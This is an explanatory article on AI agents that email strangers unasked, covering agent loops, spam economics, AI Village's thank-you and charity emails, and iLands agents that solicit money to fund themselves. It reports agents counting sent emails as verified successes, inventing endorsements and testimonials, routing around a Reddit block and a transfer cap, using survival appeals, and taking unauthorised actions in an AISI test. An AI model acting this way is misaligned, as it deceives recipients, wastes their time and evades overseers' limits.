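# AI agents that contact others unasked: incidents, wasted resources and norms for machine-to-machine interaction

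## What an agent is, whom it acts for, and who pays when it contacts a stranger

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email, with little or no human approval of each step. In the late summer of 2026, academics, journalists and programmers reported receiving messages from agents they had never heard of: a research brief for $20, questions about machine consciousness, appeals for money, and a survey of the traps that websites set for bots in their sign-up forms. Such messages cost very little to send, but reading them takes the recipient's time. People have long debated whether email senders should bear some of that burden, and messages from agents have revived the debate.

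### How an agent comes to send a message

Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, describes an agent as a text generator whose output goes straight into another program rather than to a window where its user can review it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, write that agents deal with the rest of the world, whereas chatbots deal only with their users, and that agents can work from instructions that leave a good deal unsaid. An instruction to find customers, for example, leaves open whether the agent may write to strangers.

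Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how an agent works using Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and messages. The harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final message. Codex mostly runs commands and edits files, but an agent with an email tool and a goal that a stranger might help with can contact that stranger through the same loop. A web search returns a name and an address, the model requests the email tool, and the harness sends the email without a person having to decide on it.

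When the loop ends, the agent is idle until something wakes it, such as a timer or, if the harness feeds incoming mail to the model, a reply. *Heartbeat migration*, a page in the manual for OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, describes a default job named "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes. The job reports to the agent's owner, not to outsiders, and the agent can finish silently when it has nothing to report. At that rate, though, the agent has 48 chances a day to find something to do, and what it does depends on its tools and instructions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one set of instructions that lets an agent search the web freely but tells it to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. This is a sensible rule, but an operator can leave it out because it is only text in a prompt.

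All of this costs money. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. A model can take into account only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context. Bolin explains that Codex's harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so the prompt keeps growing. Suppose two agents exchange 100 messages of 200 tokens each. The messages contain 20,000 tokens, but if each agent rereads everything before each reply, together they process 990,000 tokens of earlier messages. Harnesses reduce this by reusing earlier computation and replacing old messages with a summary, but a long exchange still costs much more than the length of its messages would suggest.

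### Principal, operator and recipient

The principal is the person, organisation or other agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Economists already used the word for anyone who hires a human agent, and *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, applies it to the consumer or firm that deploys an AI agent. The operator is whoever runs the agent and can stop it. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer for personal errands is both principal and operator, while on a hosted service the operator may be the platform. The recipient is the person, website or agent that the agent contacts.

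In the simplest case, an agent acts for a person or a company. Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes how a marketing agent for a company called Organ treated a public comment as a sales opening and emailed the founder of a business called DB Pro. An agent can also act for another agent. Chan and colleagues mention agents that create sub-agents and divide a task among them. A recipient at the end of such a delegation chain may have trouble finding the person at the top.

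In the third arrangement, the agent writes to strangers to earn money for its own running costs. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, printed a message signed "Tenner (the agent)". According to the message, Tenner had a rented server, a metered budget for model use, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. Its rules forbade it to use its operator's identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. On iLands, a platform where users set up agents that sell small services by email, earnings can also pay for the agents' tokens. "Operator" fits these cases better than "principal", because perhaps nobody wanted the particular emails that went out, but somebody set the task and somebody can switch the agent off. Kgomo therefore wants an agent's first message to tell the recipient who authorised it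 and how to reach someone able to stop it.

### What makes contact unsolicited

Unsolicited contact is a message or request that the recipient neither asked for nor agreed in advance to receive. The definition depends only on consent, so unsolicited contact need not be fraudulent or unwelcome. Fraud requires deceit. Tenner's email was unsolicited but showed no obvious sign of fraud, since Tenner disclosed in the opening line that it was an AI and ended with "No ask". A customer who has agreed to receive a shop's offers, however, can still receive a dishonest one. Similarly, a note from a long-lost friend is unsolicited but usually welcome, while a subscriber may come to dread a newsletter they asked for.

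On 8 September 2026, an iLands agent named Christopher wrote to Kgomo about Caveat, Kgomo's self-hosted publishing tool. Christopher argued that Caveat's real rival was a different product from the one Kgomo had in mind, and offered to write a short paid memo on the subject. The criticism was specific and Kgomo found it worth arguing with, though he had not invited it. Christopher added that "no is a complete answer", which is courteous, but a recipient can find out whether it is true only by refusing and waiting to see what happens.

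Spamhaus, whose blocklists mail systems use to reject spam, defines the word more narrowly. Spam must be both unsolicited and bulk, meaning many messages with substantively identical content. A single enquiry to a stranger about a job or a sale counts as normal email. That seems right for people, who otherwise couldn't introduce themselves to anyone.

### Why senders write too much

Take one message to a stranger. Let p be the chance of a useful reply, v the value of that reply to the sender, and c the cost of writing and sending. The sender gains on average by writing whenever

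p × v > c

The recipient's cost of dealing with the message, r, does not appear. For sender and recipient taken together, the message is worth sending only if

p × v + b > c + r

where b is the average benefit to the recipient. A message that meets the first condition and fails the second goes out anyway, and its total cost exceeds its total benefit.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) worked out this argument for ordinary email in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. When every message gets through, senders send any message worth more to them than it costs to send, and recipients can choose only whether to use the medium at all. The paper traces the waste to ignorance before first contact, when the sender does not know what the recipient would like to read and the recipient does not know what kind of sender is writing.

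In an example with invented numbers, an agent offers strangers a report for $20, and one in a thousand buys it. Researching, writing and sending each email costs 1 cent, and producing the report costs nothing extra. Each recipient spends 30 seconds on the email, which at $24 an hour comes to 20 cents. The one buyer values the report at $30 and so gains $10.

| For 1,000 emails (invented figures) | Gain | Cost | Net |
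|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | $20 | $10 | +$10 |
| Recipients, including the buyer | $10 | $200 | −$190 |
| Everyone | $30 | $210 | −$180 |

The sender makes $10, and so has reason to send another thousand. The sender would break even at one sale in 2,000 emails, but when everyone's costs are counted, the emails are worthwhile only if about one in 140 leads to a sale. If a person wrote them, at ten minutes each and the same hourly rate, each email would cost $4, and writing would pay only if more than one recipient in five bought. The labour of writing therefore used to protect recipients, though nobody had planned it.

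Real figures for older spam are even more lopsided. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or roughly $100 of cost for each dollar of revenue. This ratio shouldn't be applied to agents, which send fewer messages at a higher cost per message, but it shows how far costs can exceed revenue when senders leave r out of their calculations.

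The best amount of unsolicited contact is more than zero. According to Loder and colleagues, some messages benefit the sender enough to outweigh the reader's mild irritation, and others that recipients would welcome are never sent because writing them isn't worthwhile for the sender. Cheap agents could send some of those. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make more things worth attempting, but they also expect customised job applications to flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. An agent that researches recipients first should be better at choosing whom to contact. Whether the good effect outweighs the bad depends on how much this better targeting raises b, and the iLands emails are not encouraging about that.

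An agent also doesn't have to do this calculation before it sends a message. Its values for p and v are guesses at best, and an operator may pay for the tokens regardless of the response. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists one iLands pitch with the subject "AI agents are selling; almost nobody's buying", and says three more emails from the platform's agents arrived in the few hours it took to write the article. A business that loses money on every letter eventually stops sending them, but an agent on a subsidised budget can continue, so the formula probably understates how much gets sent.

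A message takes up a person's attention or, if the recipient is an agent, computation that somebody pays for. *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies (2026)* treats an agent's attention as a budget of tokens for reading. In that setup, even choosing what to read can use up the budget. When the budget is small, letting a model pick the messages finds more of the relevant ones but uses more tokens. Refundable deposits from senders are one way to rank messages without reading them all. Agents also add to the traffic that websites have to handle. Shahidi and colleagues cite a scheme from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many sites, which lets owners charge agents for each visit. The charge in effect makes r part of the visitor's calculation again.

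### How this differs from earlier bulk mail

Old spam was easy to throw away because it was the same for everyone. Spamhaus's technical test counts a message as spam only if the recipient's identity is irrelevant because the message would suit many other people equally well. A message from an agent that has read the recipient's work and writes about it may not meet that test, even if the agent writes to a thousand people that day. Filters that look for identical text also have less to catch. As Kgomo observes, a plausible message takes longer to reject than a stupid one because the reader has to think about whether it is right. In the formula, agents therefore lower the cost of a tailored letter and raise r.

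Separate agents also choose the same people to contact. Jeff Sebo, a New York University philosopher who writes about AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he had received roughly 40 emails from iLands agents in a week, nearly all of which began by discussing his research. The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind them. Schneier suspects that agents contact him because their models' training text presents him as someone to approach with security problems. Shane, who once received six emails from one agent within a minute, notes that her name comes up in searches for "AI writers".

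A deeper cause may be that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, as *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) replies that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remains after allowing for that, and the paper leaves open whether the effect is real. The dispute hardly matters for Sebo, because a shared prompt is enough to bring many agents to him if they have similar goals and search the same web for someone who cares about AI minds. Limiting how much each agent may send would not help him much, since forty agents can still send one email each. The platform would have to compare recipients across agents, and Tang said iLands was looking into that.

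Finally, the recipient may be an agent too, and agents are bad at staying silent. A person can end an exchange by ignoring an email, but an agent can do so only if its harness offers that option and the model selects it. In Codex, every turn ends with a message, so a harness that sends each closing message back to the sender will answer everything, including thanks and goodbyes. Models also have a habit of answering. In *NC-Bench (2026)*, a test of conversational skill run mostly on small open models, 81% of the failures on turns that should have closed an exchange were further answers. Larger models may do better. People who write instructions for agents evidently expect this problem. The file that tells an agent to ask before emailing also tells it to keep quiet in group chats when its reply would amount to "yeah" or "nice", and OpenClaw has a code, NO_REPLY, that lets an agent finish a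 check without sending anything.

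## AI Village: thank-you emails sent to programmers who had not asked for them

On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent emailed Rob Pike to thank him for his work. Pike helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the usual way of encoding text on the internet. The unsolicited email made him furious. The agent had nothing to sell and, unlike the iLands agents, did not have to earn its running costs. It belonged to AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. Models from several companies share a group chat, each with its own computer, internet access and Gmail account, and anyone can watch them work.

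Adam Binksmith, who helped create the AI Village's set-up, explains it in *How the AI Village works* (2026). The agents run in a loop like Codex's, except that most of them work by looking at screenshots and clicking. About every 40 actions, the harness prompts the agent to write notes for itself and start a new session from them. Sage sets a new goal most weeks and otherwise intervenes as little as it can.

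### From a holiday goal to Pike's inbox

On 22 December, Binksmith gave the ten agents the goal "do random acts of kindness" for the whole week, as the project's log, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), shows. He asked them to do as many kind acts as they could, for a variety of people, and to try different approaches in parallel. An act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. Programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the episode from data that the Village website loads, but he took the goal to be for Christmas Day alone.

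The agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku 4.5 would thank people in AI, Claude Opus 4.5 would email maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs on GitHub, where programmers share code. Their goal was to perform as many acts as possible. It didn't mention email or programmers, but a thank-you email takes an agent a few minutes, while a bug fix can take hours and may not work. Opus wrote first to Denis Pushkarev, who maintains the widely used code library core-js. By the end of the day, Opus had sent 11 emails and Haiku had sent 24.

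Opus turned to Pike three days later. At 18:37 UTC it reported that it had found his address by adding a suffix to the web address of one of his code changes, which reveals an author's email even when the profile hides it. Its session ended before it could write anything. Two minutes later it had typed a subject line, and by 18:42 it had typed six paragraphs of praise, but both times its session ended before it could send the email. It sent the email at 18:43. After each interruption, Opus noted what remained and said it was starting another session to finish. The four entries that Willison reproduces contain nothing about whether Pike would want the email.

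Opus used a procedure the agents called "Law M" to verify that the email had been sent. It confirmed that Gmail displayed "Message sent" and that the number of emails in its Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59, then declared "Act #3 COMPLETE". Acts 1 and 2 that morning had been emails to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. Opus was considering Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds for act 4, and Haiku had emailed both the day before.

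None of these acts counted yet under Sage's rule, since nobody had confirmed appreciating them. The agents instead counted an email as a success once it was in the Sent folder, a test they could pass without the recipient. In the earlier formula, this amounts to setting p, the chance of a useful reply, to 1. GPT-5.2 told The Carpentries, a nonprofit that teaches computing skills, that no reply was needed, which was considerate but gave up the only evidence that would have made the email count under Sage's rule.

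The log records 118 "verified acts" by Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day, but it is unclear whether all ten agents contributed. Its headline refers to hundreds of emails. These totals are rough, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary and Sage warns that it may contain inaccuracies. The only confirmed positive response it mentions came from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business.

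### The earlier emails to charities and journalists

The agents had also sent unsolicited emails in the autumn, and those were worse. In late October Sage asked them to reduce global poverty as much as they could, and they built a web tool to help people check which benefits they might qualify for. They tried to promote it on Reddit, but the site's network security blocked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then called for an immediate switch to emailing charities, according to AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025). Nothing comparable blocked their emails, and they wrote to more than 50 organisations that day. When hardly anyone answered, they sent follow-ups stressing a "TODAY ONLY" deadline. In November, when their new goal was to create a popular daily puzzle, they emailed games journalists and podcast hosts.

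Shoshannah Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025) reports about 300 attempted emails in two weeks, all from four Claude models. Most contained false statements. Most also went to addresses the agents had made up, so only a few dozen reached anybody.

The falsehoods about the benefits tool grew out of separate refusals that Heifer International, an anti-hunger charity, sent to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was validation and "social proof". The agents exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Sonnet told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had tested the tool's loading speed, when another agent had tested it. Haiku wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool, and Opus eventually claimed that Heifer was "deploying globally". Opus's notes contained both the refusal and the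 supposed endorsement, but Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning.

The puzzle emails involved no such misunderstanding, but they also went wrong, usually after the first five or ten. Sonnet 3.7 included testimonials from teachers who did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful emails, so invention wasn't inevitable, though seven is a small sample and the Claude models' emails began to go wrong at about that point. The Heifer case is discouraging for recipients because the charity's refusal gave the agents material to misuse in their next emails, which ignoring them would not have done.

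### The complaints and the ban

Pike complained on the social network Bluesky. He attacked the AI industry for its spending and environmental damage, and objected to having "your vile machines thank me for striving for simpler software". He wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Van Rossum answered the agents with one word, "Stop." Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web library React, told Opus that spamming people was not an act of kindness. He asked it to tell the whole Village this and to confirm that it had.

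On 26 December Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first, and Sage added the rule to the agents' prompt. The agents stopped their campaigns and began preparing unrequested contributions to open-source projects instead. Thirty-seven minutes after the first message, Binksmith also banned unrequested GitHub contributions and comments.

Several agents then wrote a field guide to consent and "pull-based" kindness, meaning help that people request. In it, GPT-5.1 described kindness that nobody can decline as "pressure with a smile". Atlas Goldberg, who had asked Opus for an interview, suggested a website where people could ask for help. Within hours the agents had built a form with consent boxes and a limit on the number of requests. They asked Binksmith to approve it and watched the inbox, but he did not answer that day.

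The agents probably read the recipients' complaints only after Sage had told them to stop, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a recipient's objection would have been enough to stop them. The log's summary dates the complaints to 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, before the ban. But Opus recorded sending its email to van Rossum at 18:28, and an agent quoted in the log said the two complaints validated "Adam's new policy", which did not exist until the 26th. Binksmith has since written that the agents often don't bother to read or act on incoming email, so a stranger can't rely on a reply of "Stop" to make them stop.

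### Should strangers be part of an experiment?

Willison finds it interesting to see what agents do with a vague goal, but he objects when the experiment wastes uninvolved people's time. He thinks Tekofsky's article missed this by concentrating on the errors. He writes that agents will obviously make mistakes, but Sage let them email real people with no human review. He thinks the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with humans. He also criticises the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some readers to blame Anthropic, the model's developer, for an experiment it did not run. The email linked to the Village and disclosed that an AI had written it, but it did not name Sage or give Pike a way to reach a person who could stop the agent.

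Binksmith replied that Sage wants to know how well agents handle real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event, and that the agents need access to the outside world to attempt these. He wrote that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so Sage had not really grappled with the question. He conceded that Sage should probably have changed the prompt when the agents began writing to charities, and he expected the time wasted to be minimal.

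He is probably right about the time, since 157 emails at 30 seconds each take less than an hour and twenty minutes to read. But Pike resented being thanked by a machine whose makers he despises, and an estimate of r based on reading time leaves that out.

The explanation for the delay is less convincing. Tekofsky's article about the 300 emails appeared on 21 November, a month before the kindness goal, so Sage knew that its agents would write to strangers in bulk. It had treated the emails as a problem of honesty. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026) lists the spam among several failures of oversight that "could have been foreseen", but adds that their severity was hard to predict.

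Tekofsky argues that watching agents in the open is valuable because ordinary benchmarks don't show what an agent does with a computer and an open-ended goal. For example, the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity and, with help from people in the chat, brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. A simulation could not have established that anyone would come. But Sage could have seen the agents' decision to write to Pike, and every word of the message, by holding the email before it went out. Only the reactions required real recipients. Those reactions were informative, but Sage could have looked for volunteers to receive the emails, although their responses would have been less natural.

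Willison's remedy of requiring human approval also has a weakness. Binksmith said that people reacted more negatively than Sage would have predicted, so a reviewer there might well have approved a polite note to Pike. Approval would more reliably have reduced the number of emails, because each one would again have required some human attention from the sender. A reviewer reading well over a hundred similar thank-you notes would surely have asked what they were for long before the end.

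Other experiments have imposed more on outsiders. Willison (2026) returned to the subject in May, when he wrote about an agent running a café in Stockholm. The agent sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own mistakes, and sent the police a diagram that they returned for revision. Willison thought this was much worse than an unwanted thank-you because suppliers and police had to do actual work. In August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a more serious case in its *Incident Report* (2026). It reported that agents in a cybersecurity test took unauthorised action aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and found no evidence that their actions caused harm. It now intends to justify such access case by case and monitor tests as they run.

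### After the prompt change

Willison at first thought a new instruction was a poor fix because Sage could disable the email accounts instead. He changed his mind when he realised that an agent with an unrestricted computer could register for free webmail. Sage therefore had to rely partly on instructions unless it also restricted what the computers could reach.

The immediate response shows that the agents could follow a clear rule, at least with Sage watching and soon after a direct message in the chat, but not that they had become better at judging what strangers want. Their first substitute for email was another kind of unrequested contact. The field guide is sensible, but models write fluently about most things, so it is weak evidence of better judgement. A proper test would remove the rule and set another goal that rewards contact, preferably with several copies of each model. In 2025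 the Village relied on one copy of each model, with its own accumulated memory, and Tekofsky warns against generalising from that year's results.

By June 2026 Sage had gone beyond the ban and required agents to use a "request outreach approval" tool before contacting real people or posting on sites meant for humans. Agents submit the recipient and the text, and Sage approves only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient. Binksmith explains that agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it at all. This is Sage's most useful finding about outreach, because it means the fault lies in b, the benefit to the recipient, and a more accurate or better-written email would not fix it. Sage has thus largely adopted Willison's position, and the Village has continued with more than 15 agents. The tool still depends on the agents' obedience, because when Sage refuses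 a request, the harness only prompts the agent not to go ahead.

Agents need no approval to reply to people who wrote first or to message AIs outside the Village. They have used the second exemption heavily. In March 2026 Sage asked the agents to contact outside agents, and within half an hour they had opened more than 20 outreach issues (public requests or comments) on other agent projects, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). Some of the issues they reported opening did not exist. People often read these pages too, so contacting an agent this way is hard to separate from contacting its maintainer.

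Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that the agents directed most of that year's charity appeal at other AIs. On ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents with 37 writers, Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, or about 55 for every post on the site. The ban on emailing people may have contributed, but Tekofsky points to a simpler cause, which is that the agents had just spent a week talking to other agents and carried on. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that the agents on these sites were talking to themselves in circles and listed the threads in its notes to avoid them. When it later condensed those notes, it reduced the list to a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

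## iLands: agents that email strangers to pay for their own computing

The AI Village's agents wrote to Pike because a person had set them a goal for the week. Agents on iLands always have a reason to contact strangers, because each one pays for its computing from a balance and stops when the balance reaches zero. In August and September 2026 they offered paid work to so many journalists, academics and founders that some of them published the emails.

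### A balance that every action reduces

PawLogic, the start-up behind iLands, opened the platform to the public in late July. Users create agents in a phone app, and each agent retains its memory from day to day, takes on jobs for people or other agents, and keeps what it earns. Reasoning, communicating and using tools all consume the platform's own currency, iLands tokens, according to PawLogic's launch announcement, *iLands launches* (2026). An agent that runs out of tokens becomes dormant but keeps its history and possessions. PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, calls this state "Deep Rest" and describes it as recoverable. Citing the platform's documentation, Kgomo adds that agents with the relevant permissions can have their own email addresses, search the web and contact people.

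In a post on X, which the journalist Ernie Smith reproduced in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Tang wrote that about 1,000 iLands tokens correspond to $1 of computing. Tang also wrote that the platform had more than 27,000 agents, which spent about 230 tokens a day on average, and that each new agent started with 3,000 to 10,000.

| | iLands tokens | Dollars | Days of running at the average rate |
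|---|---|---|---|
| One day's spending | 230 | $0.23 | 1 |
| Smallest starting balance | 3,000 | $3 | 13 |
| Largest starting balance | 10,000 | $10 | 43 |
| One $20 sale | 20,000 | $20 | 87 |

So a single $20 job can keep an agent running for almost three months, assuming the platform takes no share of the sale. For all 27,000 agents to cover their own costs, people outside the platform would have to buy about 310 of these jobs every day.

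Only 173 agents, fewer than one in a hundred, were in Deep Rest when Tang wrote. This is weak evidence that the others were earning enough to pay for their computing. The platform was very new, so many agents would still have been using up their starting balances. Owners can also add money, and Tang wrote that the company was covering a lot of the cost.

### Why nobody needs to tell an agent to send spam

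In the earlier condition for writing, p × v > c, an iLands agent's v is the price of the work on offer, p is the chance that the recipient buys it, and c is what the email uses up in iLands tokens. Tang's figures don't include the cost of an email, so assume that finding a recipient, reading their work and writing to them takes 50 iLands tokens, or 5 cents. For a $20 job, the condition becomes

p × $20 > $0.05, or p > 1/400

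The agent covers its costs if one person in 400 buys. It needs one buyer in 100 if an email really costs 20 cents, or one in 2,000 if an email costs 1 cent.

An agent with a shrinking balance, an email tool and some text about earning its keep will therefore tend to write to strangers without being told to. Other agents are poor customers because most of them are short of money too, and a user who can create an agent for a job has little reason to hire somebody else's. An agent that did nothing would save tokens but only postpone Deep Rest. PawLogic describes scarcity on the platform as "a natural constraint rather than a forced script". That may well be accurate, but scarcity can still lead agents to send people a lot of unsolicited email, as a script would.

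An agent would also need a long time to discover that emailing doesn't pay. It would have to send about 1,200 emails without a sale to be 95% confident that fewer than one recipient in 400 will buy. Those emails would cost $60 at 5 cents each, but the starting balances cover only 60 to 200 emails. Even if one recipient in 400 did buy, about six in ten of the agents with the largest balance would send all 200 emails and sell nothing. An agent can therefore learn very little from its own failures, whereas PawLogic could pool the results of thousands of agents and presumably have an answer within days.

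During an earlier three-week beta, according to PawLogic's announcement, some iLands agents formed a group called Sanctuary, which pooled tokens to rescue agents close to dormancy. When the platform capped daily transfers, the group started keeping IOUs. PawLogic offers this as evidence of an emerging society. Whether or not it is, the agents got around the transfer limit, and they might get around a limit on email too.

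PawLogic also plans to use outcomes on the platform to update the underlying models. For now, an agent adapts only through things like its memory and stored skills. Training on sales could teach agents to pick better customers, or it could reward persistence, because the annoyance of the 399 recipients who didn't buy mostly goes unrecorded.

### What arrived in August and September

Jeff Sebo noticed the first email on 9 September and counted roughly 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other. A few only asked questions, such as about AI embodiment, but Koebler quotes him as saying that most requested money, as a donation or in exchange for work. At the 20 cents of reading time per email assumed earlier, the emails cost Sebo about $8, enough to run an average agent for five weeks. At the assumed 5 cents per email, sending them cost about $2 in total.

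Over three days, Smith received more than a dozen emails offering to do his research for about $25. The first, signed Leo Ashford, pointed out that the error page on his website repeats a myth about the origin of the "404" code. Smith himself calls it a longstanding myth, so the correction was apparently right, but it served to introduce a sales pitch. Smith is a freelance writer who covers the history of the internet, and he was insulted that bots were trying to sell him the work he does for a living. Better research would not fix this targeting, because an agent that searches for people interested in forgotten parts of the web will find people who already write about them, who are more likely to be competitors than customers.

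One of the platform's own agents, favour_ilands (2026), later confirmed the main facts in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, but objected that Smith gave different counts in different places, half a dozen emails in two days and over a dozen in three. Both counts could be right if the agents were sending emails more often by the third day. The total number of people the agents emailed is less certain, because nobody outside PawLogic has the delivery records.

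It is often hard to imagine anyone buying what the agents offered. Koebler lists a fact check for $20, small errors found in out-of-print maps, descriptions of street-view images, and reports on what exposed surveillance cameras were showing. One agent asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is. Another wrote that it had received a cold email from an anonymous stranger who wanted free content "with tighter deadlines and worse manners". Koebler reads this as annoyance. It at least suggests that the emails quickly became material for further emails. Kgomo reproduces part of a similar message, dated 2 September, in which a self-described AI journalist called Sam Ellis asked the philosopher Toby Ord about agents that write to researchers for help or funding.

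Many of the emails also appealed to the agent's survival. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reports that the news site Futurism received more than a dozen emails in six weeks. An agent called Yun wrote that it had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 outside the platform. Its listing had gone 26 days without an order, and it called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". Yun's profile picture looks like a child of about twelve, and Tangermann read the picture and the email together as suggesting that refusing to pay would get a child unplugged.

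The appeals overstate what happens to an agent that fails to sell anything, because Deep Rest is recoverable and preserves the agent's memory. As Kgomo remarks of such messages, a claim of distress in an email can't settle whether the agent minds going dormant. The same words could come from the model's training, the platform's design or the owner's instructions. In the formula, a line about survival adds almost nothing to the cost of an email and might raise p, so one would expect to see it whether or not the agent minds. The line was also especially likely to affect Sebo, who works on whether AI systems can have welfare.

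Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, followed the activity of one agent, Valdris, through its public notes. Valdris had written a short adventure for the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons and priced it at 2,500 iLands tokens, or $2.50. On 11 September it asked Rascal, a site that covers such games, to announce the adventure. The next day it read the guidelines of another site, EN World, found that they exclude AI-generated work and did not contact the site. On 15 September it looked up contact details for three more outlets. On 16 September a member of Rascal's staff, who hadn't realised that Valdris was an agent, replied with the site's policy against AI, and Valdris recorded that Rascal had "said no today".

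At that price, on the 5-cent assumption, Valdris needed one buyer for every 50 emails. Codega thought the adventure was garbage, with three dragons in a story for beginners and none of the game statistics a referee needs to run it. Codega suspects the agent's user, "Maltrix", told it to write and market something. If so, a person wanted the selling, though perhaps not any particular email.

### Tenner, which had a day to earn $5.25

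An agent's budget can have this effect without a platform like iLands. Tenner, the agent that had a day to bring its wallet to $10, told Schneier it was an instance of Anthropic's Claude. It had set up its own mail server and reported that other servers accepted six of the seven messages it sent.

In its email, Tenner mostly explained why it had not made the money. It had never reached an identity check. Some sites stopped it with tests meant to block automated sign-ups, and others rejected its server's address or treated its account as too new. Ordinary payment services took two days to settle, which was longer than it had. A market that offers paid tasks to agents required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50, and Tenner's wallet could not cover the stake. These are the agent's own claims, and Schneier called the two emails he printed "vaguely coherent".

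The formula explains the iLands pitches better than it explains Tenner. Tenner offered its findings for free and wrote that it would rather have them used than funded, and Schneier could hardly have paid in time anyway. The agent seems to have gone around the internet because it needed money. It collected a list of obstacles there, then looked for somebody who would care about them. Some of Sebo's correspondents also asked for nothing. A budget gives an agent a reason to approach people, but an agent with an email tool and something to report may write even when it has nothing to sell.

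The idea of making an agent pay its own way was not new either. *The Graveyard*, on the website build or die, lists 66 agents that ran until a deposit was gone or their user stopped them. Its epitaphs go back to February 2026. One of the agents had just added a pop-up to collect subscribers and expressed regret that it would not get to use the email list.

### The case for writing to strangers openly

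Some recipients thought reasonably well of these emails. Jay, the founder of DB Pro, got an iLands pitch from an agent called Razzlo after mentioning his database software on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Razzlo named his competitors, offered to research what their users complain about, gave a price of $20 and a deadline of 48 hours, and promised not to follow up. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, Jay finds no fault with the targeting. He credits both agents that emailed him with saying they were AI, and prefers that to an automated email made to look handwritten.

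There is a decent argument for these emails, since people accept cold approaches from human freelancers and editors invite them. A small company that can't afford a consultant might be glad of a competent $20 report, but it can't ask for one it doesn't know exists. The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Fast Company that a self-described Claude agent had engaged with a very recent paper of his "in quite a sophisticated way". The second agent to write to Schneier had surveyed almost 500 servers of Lemmy, a network of discussion forums. It found eight whose sign-up forms contained instructions meant to catch bots, one of them in invisible characters. A security researcher might well want to hear about this small but real finding.

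Disclosure lets the recipient decide at once how much attention to give, but it puts the sender at a disadvantage. Tenner reported that websites turned it away in the same way whether or not it declared itself a bot, which gives agents a reason not to disclose. Agents would have the same reason to conceal what they are in email if recipients treated honest agents no better than dishonest ones.

The agents' respect for published rules is harder to assess. Valdris left EN World alone, and Yun wrote that it had skipped an outlet with a policy against AI-written submissions. This suggests that a clear notice on a website can prevent some emails. But p is close to zero for an outlet that refuses all AI work, so an agent trying only to save iLands tokens would have done the same. A better test would be whether the agents email a recipient who dislikes cold email but often buys.

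Jay objects to the number of people an agent can email, since Razzlo could start on the next founder as soon as it had finished with him. He proposes that an agent should write once and stop unless it gets a reply, name the public source that led it to the recipient, and contact only people whom its owner would have contacted personally. The last rule would limit the number of emails most, because an owner who has to think about each name can't approve many. Sage now requires similar approval in the AI Village, but Sage checks every message, while Jay's rule would rely on thousands of owners to restrain themselves.

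### Tang's remedies, and forty agents with one idea

Tang did not answer Tedium's first request for comment, but he replied to Sebo on X within days of Sebo's complaint and apologised. He wrote elsewhere that "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox." He said that a review had found no directive behind the emails, and that iLands had added a way to unsubscribe. It was still reviewing deduplication across agents, limits on how fast agents can send, and controls to stop contact, he said.

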